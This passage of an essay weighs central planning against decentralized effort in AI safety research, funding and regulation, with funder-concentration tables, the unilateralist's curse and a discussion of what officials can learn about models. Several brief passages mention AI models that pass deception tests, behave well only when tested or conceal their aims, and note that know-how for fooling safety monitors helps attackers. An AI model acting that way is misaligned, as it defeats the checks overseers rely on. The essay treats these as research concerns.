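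A central plan would not by itself fix this, because the planners would lack the same unpublished results unless they had the power to demand them. Secrecy is also sometimes justified. A precise account of how to fool a monitor helps people who want to fool it as well as those who want to repair it. Polanyi's scheme has no obvious way to handle findings that should be shared with colleagues but kept from outsiders.

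The difficulty with published work is increasingly its quantity. Researchers in AI, physics and mathematics post much of their work on arXiv, a free online server, usually before peer review. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced the limit as a stopgap. She explained that until AI tools arrived, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it.

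Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, or about 1,345 a day. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. The limit on each submitter does not restrict the number of submitters, and it did not reduce the total at first. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports another record in October, with 42,152 submissions.

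The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the volume of science entering the record each month now depends on how much free time arXiv's moderators have, and no longer on how much science people are doing. She also notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years before the limit.

Most of these papers have nothing to do with AI safety, and a shortage of moderators is not the same as a shortage of readers. But moderators have the easier job. They mainly check whether a paper belongs on the server, while a researcher has to work out whether its result is true and whether it should change her plans. If volunteers can't keep up with the first task, it seems unlikely that researchers are keeping up with the second. Better software might help with the sorting, as Bernal hoped microfilm would. (If AI systems come to produce and check the results as well,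 there is a further question, which Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* raises, of whether they are tools of Polanyi's republic or citizens of it.)

### Pieces and time

Some safety research is like a jigsaw puzzle, in that people can work on separate pieces and anyone can see at once whether two of them fit. One team publishes a test for deception, another finds a way for a deceptive model to pass it, and a third repairs the test, all without meeting. But a method that works on today's models may fail on next year's.

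Other parts of the problem require several things to all go right. Suppose AI will be safe only if researchers find a good method, developers adopt it and governments can enforce its use. If the chances of these, to invent some numbers, are 50, 50 and 10 per cent, and independent of one another, the chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5 per cent. Brilliant research that raised the first figure to 90 per cent would bring the total to 4.5 per cent, while modest progress that raised the enforcement figure to 30 per cent would bring it to 7.5 per cent.

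Mutual adjustment does little to help researchers notice neglected problems. It draws them to the step that recent results have just made possible, which is usually near where many people already work. If few people work on enforcement, few results appear there to attract others.

Decentralized research can also be slow. Physicists took eleven years to accept the quantum theory that Max Planck discovered in 1900, and Polanyi gave this as an example of the system working. That pace will alarm anyone who expects extremely capable AI within a few years. But planning is slow too, and a plan that takes a year to agree on may be out of date by the time it is adopted. A short deadline is a better argument for directing the few tasks that people already know they need than for directing all research.

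### The case for a central plan

Supporters of a central plan for AI safety fear that researchers may do skilled work that turns out to be useless. They compare these researchers to a carpenter who hears that the town is building a community centre and spends months making a beautiful door, then finds that the building is an open pavilion without walls. A group of door-makers could coordinate perfectly, sharing hinges and avoiding duplicate work, and still make doors that the building can't use.

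One such supporter, who came to AI safety from business, asked about 30 people in the field what the overall plan was and found no agreement. Many did not think of their own work as part of a plan. These were informal conversations with a small sample, but the supporter also proposes a test that anyone can apply to a project, which is to ask whether AI would be safe if the project succeeded completely. A protocol that could control even a hostile superintelligence would fail this test, because somebody would still have to make every developer use it. A training method that solved alignment would fail if companies declined to pay for rebuilding their systems around it. A treaty between the United States and China would leave open how to enforce it and what to do about everyone else.

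On this view, the neglected problem is getting solutions adopted, and a plan would make the neglect obvious. The supporter's deliberately crude draft lists four problems to solve (misaligned systems, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and requires a way to enforce the solutions worldwide. Readers could expand each item for more detail. The plan would be kept in one public place, and the community would revise it whenever enough people agreed on something better. Critics should ideally propose a replacement, since rejecting the best available plan leaves everyone without one. Until somebody finds a better plan, a visible flaw in the current one would attract people and money to fix it.

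This is a serious argument, and most of it holds even if knowledge is dispersed. Someone without an engineer's local knowledge can notice that a method has no route to adoption, and outsiders may see this more easily than people inside a laboratory.

The proposed rules for revision are weaker. An engineer who knows that a bridge has a crack should report it even if she can't design another bridge. The supporter partly concedes this by allowing people who are good only at finding faults to add them to a list of issues. Voting is a doubtful way to settle the rest, because it works best on questions that most voters can judge, and only a handful of people may be able to judge each detailed question in such a plan. A website for ranking AI safety plans already exists, but only one plan had a score above zero when a sympathetic reader checked it.

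Supporters of a single plan say it should include many approaches if people agree that a broad search is valuable. This is their answer to the familiar worry that a single plan would cut off an unusual idea that later proves right. The community could, for example, spend two years trying many approaches and then concentrate on those with the best results. It could also decide how much effort to reserve for alternatives in case the main plan is wrong.

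A plan can include variety, but someone still has to decide how many approaches to include and how long to pursue them. The consensus undervalues unusual ideas, so planners who rely on it are badly placed to judge when to abandon one. A plan that only records that people are trying many things does no harm, but it does little of the reallocation that was supposed to justify it.

### A map of the gaps

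A more modest version of the plan would drop the ranking and keep the useful part, a public map of who is working on what, which problems nobody has taken up, and which results depend on steps that don't yet exist. Researchers who saw a gap on the map would remain free to decide that it could wait. Like a shared plan, the map would become central direction only if funders or employers enforced it.

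Britain tried something like this after the war. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to universities, sent the Royal Society a memorandum signed by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin. He worried that universities followed fashion when they filled posts, and so neglected important subjects. The Society's committees were to list these subjects and repeat the survey in later years. Polanyi served on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. Darwin himself called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". After a year the Society sent universities a letter with seven recommendations for new schools of research. One was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester.

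He treated this as close to proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science, but one reluctant survey with no money behind it is far too little evidence for that. The episode does show that a map can fail without doing harm. It also suggests that a list of broad subjects is of little use, so a map for AI safety would need entries like "no outside group has repeated this result on a large model" rather than "more work on evaluation".

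Polanyi proposed instead that each university hire the most distinguished scientist it could attract, whatever the subject. Manchester had chosen four physicists in a row this way, including Ernest Rutherford, and each worked in what was then a rare branch of physics. This is a good way to find promising science, but it moves resources towards subjects that already have distinguished people, and a safety problem may be urgent because no such people have taken it up.

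A gap on a map may mean that everyone overlooked a problem, that the problem is hopeless, or that people are working on it in secret. The mapmaker often can't tell which. So a map should probably name the people who claim that a gap matters and give their reasons, and having more than one map would help a lot.

Another proposal would combine large scale with local initiative. It would start with small collaborations, each bringing together basic scientists, engineers and people who work on governance around one narrow safety problem. Successful groups would join into larger ones, repeating the same pattern at every scale. The result might eventually resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where many countries share equipment that none would easily build alone. This bottom-up approach differs from projects such as the Human Genome Project, for which governments set a goal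 and then assembled the people.

Researchers can share machines without agreeing on what to study. Academic groups could examine much larger models if they had common computing facilities. Someone has to decide whose experiments run first, though, so a shared facility is not neutral. It also competes with other research for money. In the 1990s, prominent physicists from another branch of physics told the US Congress that a giant particle collider would take money from their own work, and Congress cancelled it. The proposal's supporters think universities are currently unlikely to organise such an effort on their own, so they would begin with small groups.

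### Is the field small enough to direct?

Arguments about national economies may not apply to a field as small as AI safety, which is tiny next to physics or medicine. Companies with far more staff plan their work from the top. Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, since people have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. When giving instructions costs less than making those bargains, it pays to bring the work inside a firm. As the firm grows, its managers make more mistakes and handle each extra task less well. It stops growing at roughly the point where organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market.

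Coase's argument shows that central direction can work, but not that a whole research field should have a director. A company that plans too much loses money to competitors that plan less, but a single body directing all of AI safety would have no rivals whose results could show that it had grown too large.

According to Fehér, Polanyi claimed in "The Span of Central Direction" (1948) that a spontaneous order has an "immense quantitative superiority" over a hierarchy. The idea is attractive because the number of pairs of people who might need to adjust to each other grows much faster than the group. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a good manager can keep track of them all, but a thousand people form 499,500. Most of those pairs have no reason to talk, and large companies cope by dividing themselves into departments, so the count shows that direction gets harder with size but not that it becomes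 impossible at any particular size.

The kind of work probably matters more than the number of people. Fehér quotes Polanyi's view that a committee of scientists could forecast only the routine extension of what they already know. Routine extension is valuable in AI safety, where somebody should run the same tests on each new model, repeat important experiments and record incidents. Scientists left to follow professional standards will tend to neglect these tasks because they win little admiration, but a director can assign them without foreseeing any discovery.

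A small field is easier to direct, but it is also easier to mislead because smallness weakens mutual adjustment. The scientific standards Polanyi described depend on many overlapping areas of competence, so that no clique controls the judgment of any subject. If only five people can assess a certain kind of work, and three of them are former colleagues, outsiders can learn little from their agreement.

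### Freedom to choose problems

Some of the best evidence on scientific freedom comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied medical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. HHMI chooses people instead of projects. It funds them for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health typically support a defined project for a shorter period and are harder to renew after early failure.

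HHMI picks scientists who are already successful, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its support. The economists therefore compared several dozen investigators whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. By their estimate, HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent.

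The HHMI scientists also failed more often. They published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. This is the study's most persuasive evidence that they were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, there would be no obvious reason for them to produce more flops as well as more hits.

HHMI gave researchers freedom, generous funding, long grants and patience all together, so Azoulay and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. They also measured success largely by citations, which reflect what other scientists find useful. A safety researcher with the same freedom might produce a much-cited paper without helping to solve the adoption problem. HHMI is also a large central body that chose the people and let them choose the problems, a combination that neither Polanyi's admirers nor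 the supporters of a single plan usually have in mind.

### The Manhattan Project

In January 1945, someone on a BBC radio programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi later told the story to show that nobody can steer science towards practical benefits. Einstein had begun the work that led to relativity half a century before the bomb, and he could not have had it in mind.

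But while the two men were on the air, tens of thousands of people in the United States were building that bomb under central direction. The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample to the claim that directed research stops making progress. When it began, physicists already knew that splitting uranium released energy and neutrons, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enormous difficulties remained, but the goal was clear, and a single test would show whether the project had reached it.

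The Manhattan Project's directors paid for several ways of separating uranium and for another route through plutonium. In 1944 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory discovered that the plutonium from the project's reactors would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned. The laboratory's leaders reorganised it within weeks around a much harder design. Independent groups waiting for each other's publications would probably not have moved so fast. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that its scientists discuss their problems openly with each other, so some mutual adjustment took place within the laboratory too.

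Parts of AI safety could have a project of this kind today. An agreement to limit AI training might need chips that reliably report how much computing they have done. Engineers could specify what such a chip must do and pay rival teams to try to defeat it. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for an AI system with trustworthy aims, because a system that behaved well only during tests could pass every test engineers know how to set.

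## One large funder or many

Researchers who choose their own problems still need funding. Outside companies and governments, much of the money for AI safety comes from donors, and a few organisations decide where most of it goes. People have compared this arrangement with Soviet planning more directly than they have any other part of the field.

### A dozen grantmakers

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, has long funded AI safety work. In 2022, when money was pouring into the movement, one member counted about a dozen people giving out hundreds of millions of dollars on its behalf. He argued that, like the Soviet officials who tried to set the right price for every good, they would struggle because they couldn't know enough, however clever and hard-working they were.

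Grantmakers cope by taking shortcuts. They ask whether someone they know can vouch for the applicant, whether the applicant has an impressive background, and whether the applicant shares their view of what would help. Each question is sensible, but people far from the movement's hubs have fewer contacts to vouch for them. If all grantmakers take the same shortcuts, they all overlook the same people. Similarly, a second virus scanner adds nothing if it catches the same 90 per cent of viruses as the first. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90 per cent of what the first missed, and together they catch 99 per cent.

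This is the dispersal premise applied to grants, and it fits them well. The rest of the Soviet comparison is looser. A foundation can't stop anyone else from paying for a project it has rejected, and the lack of a price for safety hampers small foundations as much as large ones. An investor who backs a good company that everyone else overlooked makes money and has more to invest next time, but a donor who backs an overlooked safety project gets no money back. Adding funders therefore brings in more local knowledge, but nothing moves money towards the funders who spend it best.

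A broader criticism is that effective altruism centralises people's choices as well as their donations. Its organisations recommend causes and careers, so a mistake in their advice spreads to everyone who follows it. They also tend to recommend what seems most valuable in general over what a particular person is relatively good at. A gifted hospital administrator may do more good by running hospitals than by becoming a mediocre safety researcher, and in a market she would get some hint of this from her salary. But the critic who made this point also thought the movement probably supplies some public goods better than existing institutions do. This concession matters a lot here because much of AI safety is a public good.

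### When one yes is enough

An early reply to the 2022 argument was that having more independent funders makes a harmful project more likely to get money. For example, a group might publish a detailed catalogue of ways to fool safety monitors, or run a campaign so clumsy that legislators stop listening to anyone in the field. Such a project may need only one funder, so whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic one.

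Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine *N* people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could start a project alone. Their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the project is bad, and each person independently has a probability *p* of thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two for hunting in 1859.

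Suppose, with invented numbers, that each funder has a 50 per cent chance of missing a certain good project and a 10 per cent chance of funding a certain harmful one. Five independent funders will all miss the good project only 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent, of the time. But at least one will fund the harmful project 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, of the time. Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
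|---|---|---|
| One funder | 50% | 10% |
| Five independent funders | 97% | 41% |
| Five funders who all follow one adviser half the time | 73% | 25% |
| Five independent funders, at least two of whom must approve | 81% | 8% |

Going from one funder to five independent ones raises the good project's chance of being funded by 47 percentage points and the harmful project's by 31. If nine good proposals arrive for every harmful one, five funders are better unless the harmful project does more than about 14 times as much harm as a good one does good. A grant that harmful would be very unusual in most areas of charity, but it might not be in AI safety.

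A shared adviser makes the five funders behave more like one. In the table, following the adviser half the time halves both the extra good and the extra harm from having more funders, so it doesn't change whether the good outweighs the harm.

Requiring a second funder's approval works better on both counts than relying on a single funder, because two people who judge a harmful project separately seldom both mistake it for a good one. If the funders always followed the same adviser, the rule would achieve nothing. Stricter rules soon reject too many good projects. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. If all five funders had to approve, the good project would get money only 3 per cent of the time.

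Funders can also protect themselves without meeting, by each setting a higher bar. In one of the paper's examples, the values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Someone deciding alone should back any project with an estimated value above zero. Each of two people should require an estimate of 0.54, and each of four should require 1. If four people all use a bar of zero, the chance that at least one of them backs a project worth −1 is about 50 per cent. Raising the bar to 1 cuts that to about 9 per cent, and still leaves a 94 per cent chance that at least one backs a project worth +1. For this reason, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in any group of independent agents. But each funder has to know roughly how many others could pay for the same project, and a rich newcomer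 unaware of the rule could undo much of the benefit.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people already conform too much. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that, judging by history, universal conformity might not have done more good than harm, since mavericks often started what people now regard as progress. This is a good reason not to apply the principle of conformity everywhere. But history is a poor guide to the worst cases, because humanity survived every mistake in it.

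Several participants in the 2022 debate wanted to keep many funders while limiting the danger. One suggested that a central team screen out clearly harmful projects and let donors choose freely among the rest. Another suggested trying new kinds of grantmaking first in fields such as global health, where a bad grant mostly wastes money. A third wanted grantmakers to tell rejected applicants plainly when a project looked dangerous, since the applicants might otherwise take it to a less careful donor. Screening is the most promising of these ideas, because screeners need to recognise danger but don't have to predict which harmless projects will succeed.

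### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a regularly updated digest of the field's funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The summer 2026 edition lists 11 funders, and the shares below are calculated from its full table. The table gives only one annual figure for each of two small funds, so that figure is counted in both years.

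| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 72% | $1,000m | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $350m | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | 5% | $100m | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $30m | 2% |
| Six others | $29m | 5% | $63m | 4% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For AI safety, that number was about 1.8 in 2025 and should be about 2.7 in 2026. So funding is becoming less concentrated, even though the largest funder expects to spend two and a half times as much as before.

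These figures are rough. The 2025 figure for Coefficient includes only public grants, and the 2026 figure for Longview extrapolates from the first half of the year. The table counts some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds an organisation that makes its own grants. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Including that spending would make Coefficient look smaller, but it wouldn't give more funding options to an independent evaluator that refuses company money.

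A funder's share of total funding also matters less than whether another funder could replace it. An adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Transformer, an AI publication that reports on the influence of large donors, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

### A second funder of the same size

The same adviser argued in 2026 that two organisations of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as large. At present, one programme officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a charity survives. A scandal at the dominant funder would damage the whole field. This partly happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, collapsed. One organisation is also unlikely to be good at assessing both a $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established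 one, because the two grants require different speeds and checks.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which concedes that Coefficient has blind spots and holds a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Coefficient had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which has raised about $10 million a year, was already making some grants in that area, and Coefficient was glad of it. This is only one case, but the admission is more credible because Coefficient had no obvious reason to make itself look slow. The case also suggests that a second funder can be useful even if it is much smaller than the first.

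New foundations have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation may hire them away from an existing one. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on disease. Two funders may also accidentally pay the same group for the same work. And funders need some private information about applicants, such as why a former employer would not rehire them, which five close colleagues can share more easily than a hundred strangers can.

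One defender of central grantmaking compared the best experts with chess masters, whose reasons weaker players can't follow even with a move-by-move explanation. But chess players improve by losing games and finding out why, whereas a grantmaker who rejects a project usually doesn't learn what it would have achieved unless someone else funds it. A second funder that backs such projects supplies some of the evidence that the correction premise needs, because their results show whether the first funder was right to refuse.

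The adviser who favours two funders is much less worried about the unilateralist's curse than about a lone funder with no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He expects fewer than 15 large funders and thinks they could consult each other. That is reasonable, though consulting each other about everything would make them somewhat less independent. They should share warnings about dangerous projects freely but be slower to share opinions about promising ones.

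He also doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year. Berger told Smith in the summer of 2026 that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much that year as in all of 2025. So one organisation can increase its giving faster than the argument implied, although this doesn't show that the money was spent well.

### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. If they gave 1 per cent of that to AI safety in a year, they would spend more on it than Coefficient expects to in 2026.

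Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a great deal, though many can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The company adds its own shares to their gifts, and it offered early employees three for every one they gave, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Roughly half the staff take part in donation matching.

Some of this money clearly won't go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the initial valuation, to a new fund if shareholders approve. But according to the announcement, safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and the main example of what the fund might do is helping workers whose jobs AI has disrupted.

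The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake that Olson put at about $130 billion. OpenAI has said that the foundation will support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on making models safer. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs this work as part of a wider programme on "resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* presents the programme as the foundation's next major undertaking. Manifund's digest lists two staff for an expected $250 million of spending in 2026, so the foundation will probably have to rely heavily on other people's judgment.

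Pollard reports that Berger said in July he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Seven rich founders, thousands of employees and a second giant foundation will soon sharply increase the number of people who can agree to fund a project, though the number of independent opinions may rise much less.

### Many donors, few opinions

Coefficient advises more than 20 donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. It says it can usually offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. One reason is that Good Ventures turns down some good projects. Another is that many groups want only a minority of their money from a single source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures.

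For some purposes, a donor who follows Coefficient's advice is as good as an independent one. A conservative policy group benefits from having a conservative donor, no matter who introduced them. A charity with five donors is also less likely to close when one loses interest. But five donors who ask the same adviser share the adviser's blind spots, and if the adviser drops a charity, they may all leave at once. Coefficient has called for new funders to correct its mistakes, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that this can work only if Anthropic's employees don't hand their decisions to Coefficient.

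It is harder to say how alike those employees are. Transformer found that nearly 30 of them had registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That shows a connection, but 30 people are a tiny part of the company. Most of its new millionaires may have no settled views about charity, which could make them more independent or more likely to seek advice from the same people as their colleagues.

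Donors whose money comes from the same company are also exposed to the same losses. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, its founders, its employees and its new fund would all have less to give. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic too, although he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit. Such a fall would be less damaging than the collapse of FTX, since charities would not have to return money that donors had earned honestly, but they could still lose several funders in a week.

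The donors also share a financial interest in Anthropic. Hundreds of its shareholders could decide separately, with the best intentions, and still all hesitate to fund a campaign to halt the training of large models. The OpenAI Foundation might fund a project that threatens only Anthropic, because it owns part of OpenAI, a rival. It is less likely to fund one that threatens both companies. Some potential recipients see a danger in taking the money at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, while the research group Epoch AI does accept company money.

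Whether many donors count as decentralized depends on the purpose of having many. A useful test is whether any of them would fund a sound project that all the others had refused. By this test, AISTOF's early grants for technical safety may have done more to decentralize the field than 20 more donors with the same adviser would.

### Regranting and quadratic funding

Regranting means giving many individuals their own budgets to award grants, instead of having one committee decide. The FTX Future Fund tried it on a large scale in 2022, before FTX collapsed, and Manifund still does it. According to the bulletin, Manifund made 234 AI safety grants in 2025, totaling about $6 million and averaging about $26,000. Coefficient's 226 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million. Regranting is evidently one way to reach projects too small for a large foundation to examine closely.

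Regranting can also use local knowledge that would be hard to put into an application. A team of filmmakers wanted to make a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. Manifund records that one regrantor, Gavin Leech, gave $97,000 of the $100,000 they raised. He admired their earlier work and could confirm their claim that they made films for less than a tenth of the usual cost. A committee of machine learning experts might well have been unable to judge that claim.

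Such records show where the money went, but not whether it did more good than a committee's grants would have. For a fair comparison, a committee and a group of regrantors could consider the same applications, and outsiders could judge the projects a few years later without knowing who had chosen them.

Regranting may change little while the money still comes from one donor. *What is effective altruism?* (Plant, 2023) compares the movement to a farmers' market where one big buyer makes about 60 per cent of the purchases. It likens regranting to that buyer, a rich landowner, giving his friends cash to spend at the stalls. If they buy what he would have bought, nothing changes, and if they don't, he will think the experiment was a mistake. This is a little too pessimistic, since a donor who knows nothing about a field may be happy to let someone else choose what to fund in it. But the donor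 still picks the regrantors and can stop funding them at any time.

Under quadratic funding, a large funder doesn't even choose who directs his money. A central pool adds to ordinary people's donations so that each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives a project $100, the square root is 10, which squares to 100, so the pool adds nothing. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, which squares to 10,000, so the pool adds $9,900. In practice, all the additions are scaled down to fit the pool's budget. The rule favours projects that many people value a little, and donors direct the central money without anyone having to gather what they know.

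The formula treats every donor as a separate source of information. A hundred colleagues who followed the same newsletter count as much as a hundred strangers who each found the project independently. One person with a hundred accounts also counts as a hundred donors. The method is therefore weakest where donors talk to each other constantly, as they do in AI safety. It also does not by itself stop a popular but harmful project, so one participant in the 2022 debate wanted to combine it with central screening.

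### Separating ideas from applicants

All these schemes still depend on somebody applying. An applicant has to notice a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and be the right person to run it. A grantmaker then has to judge all of this at once. Someone who spots a serious gap but already has a good job probably won't apply, so their local knowledge goes unused.

One proposal is for specialists in "field strategy" to look for gaps and design projects, leaving grantmakers to decide only who could carry them out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something similar. It pays a $10,000 honorarium for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each idea, then helps find funders and someone to lead the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ field strategists full-time to work on problems that don't belong to any existing organisation.

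Paying for ideas is a cheap way to collect knowledge from people who would never apply for a grant, and it lets them keep their jobs. It works less well when the idea depends on tacit knowledge. A researcher may have a sense of why an experiment will work that they can't fully explain in a project plan, and whoever takes over the plan may run a worse experiment. A funder could reduce this loss by paying the researcher to spend a day a week with the new team.

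The strategists' power would depend on who used their lists. If many funders consulted several competing lists, strategists would mostly help them notice more. If one large funder paid only for projects on a list written by three of its employees, that list would amount to central direction.

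## What governments can learn about AI systems

A regulator that misjudges an AI model can keep a useful product from everybody or let a dangerous one through, whereas a foundation that misjudges a safety project can only decline to fund it. How much officials can find out therefore matters a great deal. The dispersal premise implies that they can never find out enough, but whether that is true depends on why they lack the knowledge.

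### Why an official might not know

An official may not know something because the people who know it can't explain it, because they haven't explained it, or because nobody knows it yet. Hayek's 1945 argument is about the first case. The remedy is a disclosure rule when a company is withholding what it knows, and research when nobody knows the answer.

AI companies have knowledge of the kind Hayek described. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts of an AI agent at work may sense that a new version is behaving strangely long before she can say what is strange about it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) adds a less obvious case. A developer knows that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask the company to delete it. He could say so in one sentence, but he thinks of it as a trade-off between speed and storage, and he doesn't know which of a thousand such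 details an outsider would care about. To follow an instruction to report everything of ethical importance, he would already need the understanding that the reports were meant to produce.

Withheld knowledge is easier to deal with than tacit knowledge. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. The evaluator METR, which saw the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. None of this was tacit, so an official with the right to read the file could have known it the same day.

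The capability of the newest models is a good example of knowledge that nobody has yet. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. But these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Somebody has to pay skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes, and a week-long task costs a week's wages each time. In January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The upper bound for one recent model, Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. By March models were completing so much of the task suite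 that the results depended increasingly on choices in the analysis (METR, 2026). Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

AI performance is even harder to measure on work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The only measure was the opinion of a few experts. Even officials who obtained all the companies' internal data would still have to decide which figures to believe. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from public benchmarks with the companies' own figures for real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal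 figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so the two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Hayek saw competition as a way to discover information, but competition for customers mainly shows which AI model writes the best code. It reveals much less about which model would conceal its aims, so somebody has to investigate that deliberately.

Sometimes a company lacks some of the information it seems to be withholding. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the company's models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and their framing. If officials had demanded everything behind the report, they would have learned mainly that the company didn't have the answers either.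 A disclosure rule is therefore much more useful alongside a duty to investigate.

### The lawyer's version

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Hayek's argument to advise legislators. He argues that to write good detailed rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software. They would also need to know how people in each community treat traffic norms, how much risk each person accepts for convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. Experts might supply the science, but nobody can supply all the other information, because people often don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson gives the example that he didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house.

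AI regulators struggle to hire specialists, and even expert staff would not know how companies adjust their deployed models or weigh competing aims. So officials ask the companies, which tend to recommend rules that resemble what they already do. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to prevent a ballot measure. Lobbyists helped with the wording, and the largest platforms could bear the cost of complying more easily than their smaller rivals. He grants that the law still expanded users' rights.

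Laws also stay in force after the circumstances they were written for have changed. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to punish sophisticated criminals who broke into sensitive computer systems. An amendment in 1996 extended it to practically every computer on the internet, and before long an employee who checked social media at work against company policy was arguably committing a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not narrow the law until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons. A law that identifies dangerous AI models by the computing power used to train them could become just as outdated if developers learn to get the same abilities with less.

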